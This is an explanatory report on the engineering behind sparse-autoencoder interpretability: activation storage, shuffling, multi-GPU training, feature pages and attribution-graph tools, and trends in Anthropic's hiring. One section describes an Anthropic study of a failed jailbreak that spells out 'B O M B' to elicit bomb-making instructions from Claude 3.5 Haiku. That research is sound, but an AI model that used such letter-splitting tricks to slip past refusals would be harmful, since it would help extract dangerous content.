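The drawback of storing activations is their volume. Gemma Scope's activations for 8 billion tokens at a single location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). Covering three locations in every layer of the two smaller models took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes). Lieberum and colleagues put the project's compute at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, while Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters and stored about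 110 petabytes, five times as much as the first project, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

There are two obvious ways to store less data. The first is to store each number less precisely. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes per number. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, store each number in one byte and then compress the file. They report that this reduces storage by up to 3.6 times, and that it shrank the data for a model with a billion parameters from about 20 terabytes to about 4. These figures don't quite agree, since a 3.6-fold reduction would leave about 5.6 terabytes. The method also introduced a 12.5% error in the activations, which is sizeable, and a dictionary trained on altered activations may learn some of the alteration.

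They also found that storing activations was faster than recomputing them once training had reused each one enough times. Writing the store on several machines in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing, which matters more to a team that pays by the GPU-hour.

The second way is to store fewer activations and train on each several times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* tested this on Llama-3.1 8B by fixing the total number of training presentations and varying the number of distinct activations from 1/128 of that total up to all of it. With 1.28 billion presentations, 20 million distinct activations, or 1/64 of the total, were enough for a dictionary of 16,000 features to come within half a percentage point of the best result. A dictionary of 128,000 features took 160 million, or 1/8 of the total.

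The number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, at about 1,200 per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 34 million features would need about 41 billion, though this is a very long extrapolation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used about that many activations in total to train OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4, as reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. So the method may save the least for the largest dictionaries, where storage is the biggest problem.

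Repetition can't supply a concept that is missing from the stored data. If a concept appears in a fraction *p* of activations, and the activations were independent, the chance that a store of *U* activations contains none of it would be

$$(1-p)^{U}$$

For a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens, the chance that the sample contains no example is about 82% with 20 million activations and about 20% with 160 million. These figures are only a guide, because neighbouring activations aren't independent. But rare concepts are the main reason for building a very large dictionary, and the paper's main measure would barely change if the dictionary lacked one, because a rare concept contributes so little to the average error.

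### Shuffling a hundred terabytes

Training adjusts the autoencoder after each batch of a few thousand activations. If the texts are about a thousand tokens long, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 covers only about four documents. The autoencoder would adjust to those four and then to the next four. Anthropic's June 2024 post on scaling says it would learn spurious patterns that depend on the order of the data.

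Shuffling is trivial as long as the data fits in one machine's memory. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 billion activations of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. Its first method was to choose a random order for the whole dataset and divide the output among *K* jobs. Each job read the data from beginning to end, kept the activations that belonged in its share, and wrote them out.

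Anthropic didn't publish *K*, but it uses 100 gigabytes as an example of what a job can hold in memory. At that size, 100 terabytes of data would need 1,000 jobs. Each job would read all 100 terabytes, so together they would read 100 petabytes to produce 100 terabytes of output. At one gigabyte a second, each job would take about 28 hours, which fits Anthropic's recollection that the shuffle had gone from taking hours to taking days. The total amount read grows with the square of the data, because twice as much data needs twice as many jobs, each reading twice as much.

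The second method, which the team adapted from a post by the trading firm Jane Street, is like dealing a deck too big to hold into random piles, then shuffling each pile. In one pass, each of *N* jobs reads a different 1/*N* of the data, shuffles it in memory and cuts it into *K* files. The first files from all the jobs together contain a random 1/*K* of the dataset, the second files another 1/*K*, and so on. This replaces one big shuffle with *K* shuffles, each *K* times smaller. (Anthropic's post has *N* smaller shuffles, which looks like a slip.) If the smaller shuffles still don't fit in memory, the team runs another pass on each.

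Anthropic's example has each job hold 100 gigabytes and write a hundred files of one gigabyte. For 100 terabytes, it works out as follows:

1. In the first pass, 1,000 jobs read 100 gigabytes each and leave 100 groups of files, each group holding one terabyte.
2. In the second pass, ten jobs work on each group and divide it into 100 smaller groups of 10 gigabytes.
3. In the third pass, each of the 10,000 small groups fits in one machine's memory, so a job shuffles it and writes the final output.

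Each pass reads the whole dataset once, so three passes read 300 terabytes, about 330 times less than the first method. The jobs also write the data out three times instead of once, but the extra writing is small compared with the reading saved. The table shows the same calculation for other dataset sizes, still with 100 gigabytes per job.

| Size of the data | First method: jobs | First method: data read | Second method: passes | Second method: data read |
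|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 100 | 1 PB | 2 | 20 TB |
| 100 TB | 1,000 | 100 PB | 3 | 300 TB |
| 1 PB | 10,000 | 10,000 PB | 3 | 3 PB |

The resulting order isn't perfectly random, because every job contributes the same number of activations to each group, whereas in a true shuffle those numbers would vary a little. This is very unlikely to matter for training an autoencoder.

A much rougher shuffle may be enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. For Gemma 2 9B, a bucket takes up roughly 14 gigabytes, so one machine can shuffle it without moving data between machines. With texts of a thousand tokens, a bucket would mix about a thousand documents, and a batch of 4,096 would contain around four activations from each. The team guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much, but said it hadn't checked systematically and invited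 others to. Testing this would take some engineering too. Google used the same method again for Gemma Scope 2. If the guess is right, a rougher shuffle would have avoided the problem in Anthropic's best-known example of an engineering bottleneck, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

Someone who has built data pipelines at any large company could have written either version of the shuffle without knowing what a feature is. Testing whether the rough version is good enough takes someone who also understands how autoencoders train.

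### An autoencoder that doesn't fit on one GPU

The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width (the number of values in each activation), so the calculations below assume it is 4,096.

The encoder stores one number per feature for each position in the activation, which makes 137 billion numbers. The decoder stores as many again, for a total of about 275 billion parameters, or 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each. Adam, the optimizer in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (how the loss changes as the parameter changes) and one of their squares. That triples the total to 3.3 terabytes, which would fill more than 40 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

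The 42 GPUs that could hold the autoencoder would have no room for the data. For a batch of 4,096 activations, the encoder computes a match score for every feature on every activation. That adds 137 billion numbers, or 550 gigabytes, nearly all of which are then set to zero. These scores took up much of the memory when Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature autoencoder.

About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, so by the same arithmetic some 27 of the 42 GPUs would have been storing features that did nothing. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features in tests without precautions, but only 7% in their 16-million-feature run. They set each feature's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction at the start, and added a second loss that trains dead features to account for whatever the live ones missed. The second loss increased training compute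 by about 10%, but this small change saves more memory here than most engineering could. Anthropic already used the first measure, so the second may explain the lower share of dead features, although the two companies were working on different models.

### Dividing the features

The usual way to train a network on several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the network and processes a different part of the batch, and then the GPUs add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. This doesn't suit a giant autoencoder, because a complete copy won't fit on one GPU. Even if it did, the GPUs would have to combine 1.1 terabytes of gradients at every step, since the gradients are as large as the parameters.

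Engineers divide the features instead. Each GPU holds the encoder and decoder directions for its share of the dictionary, and every GPU receives the same batch. If features 1 to 4 are on one GPU and features 5 to 8 are on another, both receive the activation (2, 4, 2, 2) from the worked example. The first GPU computes a strength of 2 for the river feature, which gives a partial reconstruction of (0, 2, 0, 0). The second computes a strength of 4 for the French feature, which gives (2, 2, 2, 2). Adding the two gives the full reconstruction, (2, 4, 2, 2).

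That sum is the only thing the GPUs have to exchange. Once a GPU has the complete reconstruction, it can compute the error and update its own features without more data from the others, because a feature's gradient depends only on the error, the activation, and the feature's own strength and directions. For a batch of 4,096 activations of width 4,096, the partial reconstructions take up 67 megabytes on each GPU, about 16,000 times less than the gradients in the data-parallel version. With 64 GPUs, each would hold about 524,000 features, which take up 52 gigabytes including the optimizer's averages.

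Some autoencoders need a second exchange between GPUs. Gao and colleagues use a design called TopK, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the *k* strongest features for each activation. They divided the features among 512 GPUs, about 33,000 on each, so finding the strongest overall requires the GPUs to exchange candidates. They kept this exchange small by letting each GPU send at most about twice its even share. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, in which each processor selects its own quota of features and no exchange is needed. However, features on different processors are never compared, so a strong one can be dropped while a weaker one elsewhere is kept.

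Two other standard techniques for large language models didn't help OpenAI, because they rely on a network having many layers. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, but an autoencoder has only two. Fully sharded data parallelism spreads every layer over all the GPUs and gathers one layer at a time when a GPU needs it. In an autoencoder, one layer is half of the parameters.

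Gao and colleagues also avoided most of the arithmetic. A simple implementation does six large multiplications in each training step, all involving every feature. Very few features are active for any one activation, so five of the six can skip the inactive features, and only the encoder's first pass has to include them all. In theory this cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. The team also used batches of 131,072 activations, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work, which spreads the communication time over more data. They found that the larger batches did little harm to a fully trained autoencoder if the other settings were right. They wrote that training at the largest sizes could be ten times slower without improvements like these.

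### Keeping the processors supplied

For its smallest dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, Google divided the data rather than the features among its processors. An autoencoder that small finishes each step so quickly that the processors spend longer receiving activations than computing with them. Dividing the data shortens loading because each processor needs only its own part of the batch instead of the whole batch. Lieberum and colleagues recommend dividing the data just enough that loading takes slightly less time than computing, and using the remaining processors to divide the features.

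Training even a medium-sized autoencoder requires reading data very quickly. A language model trains on one integer per token, which takes a few bytes, whereas an autoencoder trains on an entire activation, about 14 kilobytes for Gemma 2 9B. Google's eight-chip setup took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations when training a dictionary of 131,000 features, or about 91,000 activations and 1.3 gigabytes a second. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

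Training several autoencoders at once on the same layer would multiply the demand on the disks if each job read the activations separately, so Google had the jobs share a buffer. Several servers, each responsible for its own part of the data, read the activations from disk into the buffer, and the training jobs took their batches from there. Because some jobs run faster than others and some crash, each job kept track of the batches it had already used, and a slow one could wait for the servers to go through the data again. As a result, two autoencoders didn't necessarily see the same data in the same order. This makes comparisons between them slightly less exact, but the team thought the gain in efficiency was well worth it.

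### Many layers at once

Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic needed for its attribution graphs, make all of these problems worse. Because a feature can write to its own layer and every later one, it needs a separate decoder direction for each. A model with 16 layers has 136 pairs of reading and writing layers, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, with 65,536 features per layer. That works out to about 20 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as 16 separate transcoders would have. With the features divided among eight GPUs, training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours. Their software also switches between two ways of computing the reconstruction. Early in training, when many features are active, it is faster to multiply by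 the whole decoder. Later, when fewer are active, it is faster to look up only the decoder vectors for those features. The second method became faster below about 20 active features for the smallest dictionary they tried and below about 100 for the largest.

The computing resources required limited what Google released. Gemma Scope 2 has single-layer autoencoders for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest. For the others, it has a different multi-layer design that covers four chosen layers. To save time, McDougall and colleagues initialised the multi-layer models with features from single-layer ones they had already trained, instead of with random numbers. They worked up from the earliest layer and left out later features that duplicated ones they had already chosen. This step takes more than engineering, because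 the person doing it has to know that the same concept tends to appear in several layers and how to recognise the copies.

Teams can reuse much of this work. According to the paper's note on contributions, McDougall did most of the project, using a training codebase that Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had mostly designed for the first release. So the project stored five times as much data without needing five times as many engineers, though it had Google's resources. Other teams have also borrowed methods. Anthropic took its shuffle from a trading firm, and OpenAI and Google split their autoencoders across GPUs with a method published for language models in 2019. Draye and colleagues have since put most of the pipeline into a free library. Teams seem to have been short of people who could adapt known solutions quickly, more than of people who could invent new ones. That shortage should ease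 as the software spreads, at least for models that outsiders can run.

### Evaluating the result

Evaluating an autoencoder requires running the language model again. The main test measures how much worse the model's predictions get when it runs on the rebuilt activations. Lieberum and colleagues did this on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. That is little for one autoencoder, but testing 2,000 of them takes some 4 billion tokens, as many as Google used to train its smallest dictionaries. On a trillion-parameter model, the test would also require an inference server that can write activations as well as record them. Goodfire used writing for steering and says its work on recording made writing much easier to build.

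Google's other main test measures how well a feature's meaning can be explained. A language model is given some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, writes an explanation of the feature, and then uses the explanation to predict which of a new set of texts activate it. Finding those texts for millions of features takes another large job on the stored activations. Researchers' tools for browsing features also use the results.

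Running an evaluation is easier than choosing what to measure. Both Gemma Scope papers, published a year apart, include the warning that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and the choice of measure can make an enormous difference. Gao and colleagues scored their 16-million-feature autoencoder in two ways. Setting the activations to zero makes GPT-4's predictions much worse, and using the autoencoder's reconstructions instead avoided 98.2% of that decline. Anthropic reported a similar kind of score, 98%, for its one-layer model. But by the second measure, training a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions in place would take only 10% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

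## Visualization and research tools

The river feature in the worked example came with a label, but training a real autoencoder produces only numbered features, and a researcher can't tell what one responds to from its direction and threshold. To find out, someone has to find the text that activates it and read it.

### What a feature page shows

Teams gather the evidence about each feature on one web page. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features from open models, one feature in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "instances of the word 'browse' and its variations". The site generated this label with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The pages also show the passages that activate the feature most, how often it is active, and which tokens it makes more or less likely to come next.

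The tokens that the browse feature makes least likely include fragments such as "utom" and "aec", which have no obvious connection with browsing. This is normal for an early layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that early features tend to respond to particular words, while features that promote particular next words are more common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers may need all of this evidence, as well as the features' connections to others, to interpret them.

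Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published pages like this for every feature in 90 dictionaries. They added a second view that lists every feature active on each token of 25 passages, and a map that places similar features near each other. They also set a standard for interpreting a feature. A researcher should be able to describe when it is active, in a way that makes sense on a diverse set of texts, and its effects on the model should fit that description.

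### Making millions of pages

For a small model, one person can collect feature examples and build a tool to view them. *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* describes running about 1.8 million tokens through a model and keeping the ten strongest examples for each of several hundred features. Its author started with Callum McDougall's visualizer, then made a lighter one.

Anthropic's pages in 2024 drew on 100 million tokens and had to cover millions of features. The obvious method is a table with a row for every token and a column for every feature, but for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that would mean

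$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$$

entries, or 3.4 quadrillion. At four bytes each they would take up 13 petabytes, more than half of what Google stored for the whole of the first Gemma Scope project. Nearly all of them would be zeros. According to Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so at most 30 billion entries matter. Storing a feature number and a strength for each would take about 240 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

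The main obstacle is the order in which the strengths are computed. The computation goes through the text token by token, but a page needs everything about one feature, whose best examples could be anywhere in the 100 million tokens. Computing the strengths is a smaller problem. If each activation has 4,096 values, as assumed earlier, matching all the activations against every feature takes about 15 GPU-hours at the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume for training.

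Anthropic first did all of this in a single job and soon outgrew it. Its June 2024 post on scaling sketches the replacement, which starts from activations the team has already stored:

1. Each job takes one slice of the text and one slice of the features. As it goes through the text, it keeps the *K* tokens on which each feature is strongest, and a random sample, ten times as large, of the tokens on which the feature is active at all.
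2. A second set of jobs, divided by feature, merges these partial lists into one list per feature.
3. A third set goes back over the text. Each job reads one slice of the stored activations and writes the parts that each group of features will need into a separate file.
4. A final set, divided by feature again, reads those files, computes how strongly each feature responds to the tokens around each example, and writes the result in a format the website can display.

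The post doesn't specify *K*, so this example uses 20. If the text is split into 100 slices, the first step produces 100 lists of 20 tokens for each feature, and the second step picks the top 20 of those 2,000. Keeping only 20 tokens per slice loses nothing, because any token in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 of its own slice.

Merging the random samples takes more care. Suppose a feature is active 10 times in one slice and 10,000 times in another. The first job passes on all 10 tokens and the second passes on 200. If the software pools them, the first slice supplies about 5% of the sample when its true share is 0.1%. This mistake wouldn't crash anything, and the page would look normal.

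The team's original process didn't include the third step. Each job in the final set loaded the activations for its own features' examples, which were scattered at random across the dataset, so it couldn't read only the data it needed. With about 11.7 million live features and up to 220 examples each, there could be 2.6 billion examples in 100 million tokens, or an average of up to 26 per token. Sorting the data by destination first is the same idea as the team's shuffle.

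### Reaching into a large model

Researchers also need to run new analyses on a model, and to change its activations and see what happens. On a small model they do this in a notebook, a document that runs code a few lines at a time and shows the results underneath. This method stops working once the model is spread over several machines. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's solution, a tool that runs the model on a server and lets a researcher control it from a notebook.

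The researcher starts a server with one line giving the model's location, and the software works out how many GPUs the model needs. The researcher then attaches a short function, called a probe, to a named point inside the model, such as the neurons of layer 4. The probe receives the activations at that point and can either save them or return altered ones for the model to use in the rest of the computation, so a researcher can use a probe to observe a neuron or switch it off. The software sends the probe to every GPU and collects the results.

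The function runs on the server, so only its result has to be sent back. To find the text that most activates each neuron, a researcher can run millions of examples through the model and keep a running list of each neuron's top ten at its layer. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sending back all the activations would be orders of magnitude slower. The top-*K* lists in the 2024 pipeline serve the same purpose for features.

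Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running models on many machines. The company soon used it for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to fit in a notebook. Loading a medium-sized model onto a GPU is slow, so the team kept servers running with the common models already loaded, which greatly reduced what Elhage and colleagues call the "time to first plot". Two of the tool's builders, Tom Conerly and Tom Henighan, later worked on the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

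Researchers write nearly all their machine-learning code in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics use web languages. Anthropic's *PySvelte*, a library released in December 2021, connects the two. Someone who knows web programming writes a chart once, such as one showing which earlier words an attention layer draws on, and colleagues can then call it from Python in their notebooks without knowing any web programming. They can also publish the result as a web page. Anthropic offered the public version only as an unsupported example and archived it the same month.

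### Interfaces for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are too large to show in a simple chart. About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows between them. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one arrow in 500, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

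Their interface lets a researcher follow one path at a time. Clicking a node shows its connections and the examples for its feature, and the researcher can pin important nodes and group similar ones. In one case, the model had to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features were active on "Digital", each for different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

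The researchers grouped features by hand. They tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. The interface speeds up the reading, but the researcher still decides which differences to ignore, and the simplified diagrams in the published papers depend on those decisions.

Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author, said in *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that getting from a prompt to a graph takes minutes once the infrastructure exists. He compared the interface to an IDE, the program in which developers write and test code, because the team does all its work there. He thought a follow-up study of a jailbreak had taken a couple of his colleagues a few days, though he hadn't worked on it.

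The interface soon spread beyond Anthropic. The company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making these graphs on open models. Participants in its fellows programme led the work with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, which hosts the interface. Earlier tools were complex and scattered over several libraries, so the new library was meant to let researchers find, view and test a circuit in one place. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna et al., 2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that by August users could also change a feature's strength from the graph page.

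Looking up features is also quick on Neuronpedia. Users can search over 50 million features and other directions, either by the text of their explanations or by running a sentence through a model to see which ones activate. On each feature's page, they can enter new text to check whether the feature is active on it.

### When the examples mislead

A page can show only a few of a feature's thousands or millions of examples, so someone has to choose them. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with some of its 20 strongest examples and linked to a larger random sample. For their best-known feature, the strongest examples were nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, objects that by Anthropic's automatic ratings, the text at the feature's median activation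 was irrelevant to the bridge. It also criticises sampling from evenly spaced bands of activation strength instead of from deciles, which would each hold the same number of activations.

The method used to sample a feature's examples can completely change what its page shows. Suppose a feature is active 1,000 times, with strengths from 0 to 10, and 900 of those activations are below 1. Taking one example from each of ten equal bands of strength gives nine from the strongest 100 activations, while taking one from each decile gives nine from the 900 weak ones. Templeton and colleagues concentrated on strong activations because these have the most effect on what the model does, and they doubted that very weak ones mean much. That is a good reason if the aim is to steer the model with the feature. Someone who wants an alert every time the feature is active needs to see typical activations, and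 would do better with deciles.

The choice of text matters as much as the sampling. Neuronpedia's page for the browse feature draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. A feature active once in a million tokens would have about three examples there and about a hundred in Anthropic's 100 million tokens. But a large collection can mislead if it is too uniform, as Anthropic found in April 2025.

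Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey, two of the company's researchers, studied a failed jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt spelled out the letters B O M B, asked the model to put them together and then asked how to make one. Earlier work had traced the model's refusal of a direct request for bomb-making instructions to features for making bombs. This time the graph contained no such features, and the arrows ran from the general idea of a bomb straight to features for harmful requests. This suggested that the word "make" hardly mattered, so the researchers replaced it with "detect", which makes the question harmless. The model still refused, saying that it didn't give advice on creating explosives. The graph didn't show why the spaced-out letters had this effect, because many of its paths ended in error nodes.

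Readers who checked the features in the graph would have seen something that contradicted this. Several of the pages seemed to be specifically about making bombs. Chen and Lindsey had labelled the features from internal pages, which drew on a different set of texts, while the published pages drew on an open dataset that was too narrow. To demonstrate the problem, they wrote new prompts and compared each feature's response with the strongest example on its public page. These are some of the results for a feature in the "bomb" group:

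| New text | Strength, as a share of the page's maximum |
|---|---|
| A username, "@Ovo bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| "In slang, what is a 'bomb'" | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| Python code defining a class named Bomb | 90.2% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The page was meant to show what activates the feature most, but it missed a username that activates it more strongly. A second feature, for harmful requests, was harder to characterize. No short prompt matched its strongest public examples, though a longer one that combined several violent topics reached 110.3%. "What's in The Anarchist Cookbook?" activated this feature about as strongly as "How do I make a bomb?" (78.2% and 78.8%).

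This covers only two features and a handful of prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, so it doesn't establish how many other pages have the same fault. The fault was serious in this case, because someone who trusted the public pages would have concluded that the refusal depended on recognising a request to make a bomb, the reverse of what the researchers had found. Readers also couldn't run Anthropic's features on their own text, whereas Neuronpedia lets visitors do this for open models. The experiment with "detect" is more convincing than either set of pages because it needs no feature labels.

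An engineer could reasonably choose a dataset because the company is free to publish it, but that dataset may lack some of the text that activates a feature. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that descriptions of features should remain accurate on diverse data, including artificial examples designed to test them. Chen and Lindsey recommend asking what kinds of text might be missing, trying new prompts by hand, and using methods that automatically search for text that strongly activates a feature.

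### Whether visualization is a speciality

Data visualization seems to be a specialty of its own at Anthropic. The June 2024 post lists it among the professional backgrounds of the interpretability team, next to neuroscience, mathematics and software engineering. Ameisen told Latent Space that the team had people who had worked on data visualization "for a very long time". They could make the diagrams themselves, but they also built tools that let researchers like him make them. He still spent a lot of time lining up arrows, because the team laid out each simplified diagram in the two 2025 papers by hand, starting from a whiteboard.

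PySvelte aimed at the same division of labour in 2021, in which a few people who know web development build tools that many others only use. Ameisen's is only one account, and it covers an unusually large project. He expected almost any other paper to need far less work.

The team also values presentation for its own sake. Anthropic's team explains on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where it publishes, that interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles. It would once have sent its work to Distill, an online journal that specialised in them but is now on hiatus. Ameisen recalled a meeting at which someone asked who had joined partly because one of the papers was so compelling, and everyone raised a hand. This shows that the papers help with recruitment, though the meeting wouldn't have included people who found them uninteresting.

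The graphics are getting cheaper to make. In 2026 Neuronpedia wrote that building an interpretability tool with a leading AI model often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", and that finding and organising the results is the harder problem. It was launching a catalogue of such tools, so it had an interest in saying so. Even if it is right, a cheap page built on the narrow dataset would have misled readers just as much. Chen and Lindsey noticed the fault because they were running an experiment on a refusal and the public pages didn't fit their findings.

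## What the job postings ask for

In April 2024 Anthropic gave applicants examples of its research engineers' projects, including Garcon, pipelines for collecting activations, faster training across many GPUs, and an interactive visualization of attention. Members of the team have written about doing most of this work, so the postings seem a fair guide to the job. They also show what an employer wanted at a given date and the salary it offered. Anthropic has rewritten its research engineer posting several times, so outsiders can compare the versions for changes in the team's mix of skills.

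### The research engineer, 2024 to 2026

In the April 2024 version, Anthropic asked for "significant software engineering experience" without specifying a number of years. Applicants didn't need research experience, but they had to want to learn about interpretability. Experience with GPUs, operating systems, large data pipelines or very large machine-learning systems was an advantage.

Later that year, Anthropic's posting for a closely related job, *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Interpretability*, specified "5-10+ years" of building software, which presumably means at least five. It still did not require research experience. By March 2025, Anthropic's *Interpretability Research Engineer* posting, as copied on a job board, asked for the same number of years plus experience with empirical AI research, meaning experiments on AI systems. Anthropic kept both requirements in January 2026, but by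 7 March it had rewritten the posting to say that "no research experience is required".

| Date | Title | Software experience | Research experience | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Research engineer | "Significant" | None listed | $280,000–520,000 |
| Autumn 2024 | ML infrastructure engineer | 5–10+ years | None listed | $280,000–625,000 |
| January 2026 | Research engineer | 5–10+ years | Some, on empirical AI projects | $315,000–560,000 |
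| March 2026 | Research engineer | 5–10+ years | Not required | $315,000–560,000 |
| August 2026 | Software engineer, infrastructure | "Significant" | Not required | $320,000–485,000 |

Between April 2024 and January 2026, the salary range for Anthropic's research engineer role rose by 12.5% at the bottom and about 8% at the top. The ranges leave out equity, which the company called "a major component" of total pay in 2024.

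The duties changed more. In April 2024 Anthropic listed four for its research engineers: to build infrastructure for running experiments and visualising results, to design and run experiments, to develop methods for reverse-engineering a model's algorithms, and to communicate the results. That month it listed the same four duties for its research scientists, word for word but in a different order.

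By January 2026 the engineers' duties had moved towards supporting research. They still implemented and analysed experiments, but Anthropic no longer mentioned developing methods, and most of the listed duties concerned workflows and tools. In March the list no longer included experiments either. Anthropic now wanted engineers to maintain the training and inference systems, fix bottlenecks, and build tools that let researchers experiment quickly. It also wanted people comfortable with "translating research needs into engineering solutions", which implies that the research needs come from other people.

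Anthropic's reason for needing engineers had also changed. In 2024 it had called superposition an engineering challenge. In March 2026 it wrote that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck", citing the safety audits it must finish by a deadline for its newest models and the special inference software that researchers use to change a model's activations while it runs. The newer reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders finding the right features. Linear probes need the same access to a running model, and so do steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does.

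The August 2026 job, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, goes further in this direction. The engineer would be an early member of a new infrastructure group within the team. They would build a secure environment in which researchers can experiment directly on the parameters of the newest models, and would also manage petabytes of research data and schedule processor use. Experience with identity checks, access controls or sandboxing (running software where it can't affect anything else) is an advantage. The title no longer includes the word "research", and none of the duties involves running an experiment.

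### The research scientist

Anthropic asks its research scientists for a "strong track record of scientific research (in any field)" and some work on interpretability. It requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but publications matter more. In March 2026 it asked applicants to link to their publications or other research outputs on the application form, and told those with none to apply for the research engineer job instead. A skilled programmer with no papers can therefore apply as an engineer, but a theorist who doesn't program fits neither job, since the company expects scientists to write code too.

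The expectation that scientists can program may be older than the team's demand for engineers. According to a note in the April 2024 scientist posting, the job first appeared in "early July", almost certainly July 2023, since the text also cites an update from May of that year. The team didn't publish *Towards Monosemanticity* until that October. If the posting mentioned code from the start, Anthropic wanted scientists who could program before it had a method to scale up.

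The two salary ranges have moved apart, together and apart again:

| Date | Research engineer | Research scientist |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $280,000–520,000 | $280,000–600,000 |
| January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 | $315,000–560,000 |
| March 2026 | $315,000–560,000 | $350,000–850,000 |

Anthropic offered engineers and scientists the same pay in January 2026. By March, the top of the scientists' range was about 50% higher than the top of the engineers', and Anthropic was still offering that in June.

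An employer that can't find enough engineers would normally raise their pay or relax its requirements. In March 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring research experience, which fits the bottleneck claim, but at about the same time it raised the pay of scientists and not of engineers, which fits it less well. The pay figures are too erratic, however, to show which kind of person the team lacked. Salaries also depend on what other companies offer, and the top of a range covers only the most senior person the company would consider. The top of the scientists' range had fallen by $40,000 between 2024 and January 2026, and nobody takes that as a sign that the team needed them less. In autumn 2024 Anthropic was offering infrastructure engineers up to $625,000, more than the scientists' maximum that April.

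### Splitting leadership between two people

In April 2024 Anthropic had three interpretability subteams and was looking for managers. According to its posting *Team Manager, Interpretability*, each subteam needs research and engineering expertise, and as it grows it also needs project management and people management. Anthropic thought that leading a larger team in all four disciplines was too much for one person to sustain, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager. The technical lead would be mainly responsible for research and technical direction. The team manager would handle careers, performance, hiring and project management, and would help set priorities.

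The company called this the default but added that other ways of dividing the work had succeeded. It wanted managers with at least two years of management experience, but considered a year of technical work an advantage rather than a requirement. The team's 17 people were split into three subteams of about six on average, so Anthropic was probably planning for growth more than relieving overworked leaders.

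In a November 2024 copy, Anthropic reused the passage about the four disciplines but dropped the remark about other arrangements, and it listed people, projects and performance as the manager's main responsibilities. In January 2026 it still paired the manager with a research lead, but the manager's role had become more technical. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* invited applications for future openings because the team had none at the time. Applicants now needed a background in machine learning or a related field and two to five years of experience leading highly technical teams. They would help the research lead set the direction, turn research ideas into concrete goals, and maintain a deep understanding of the team's technical work.

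The manager's salary range was $320,000–485,000 in 2024 and $340,000–425,000 in January 2026. By then, the top of the range was $135,000 below the top for engineers and scientists, although the bottom was higher. A senior engineer can therefore earn a higher base salary than their manager. This makes the split more practical, because good researchers don't have to become managers to be paid more.

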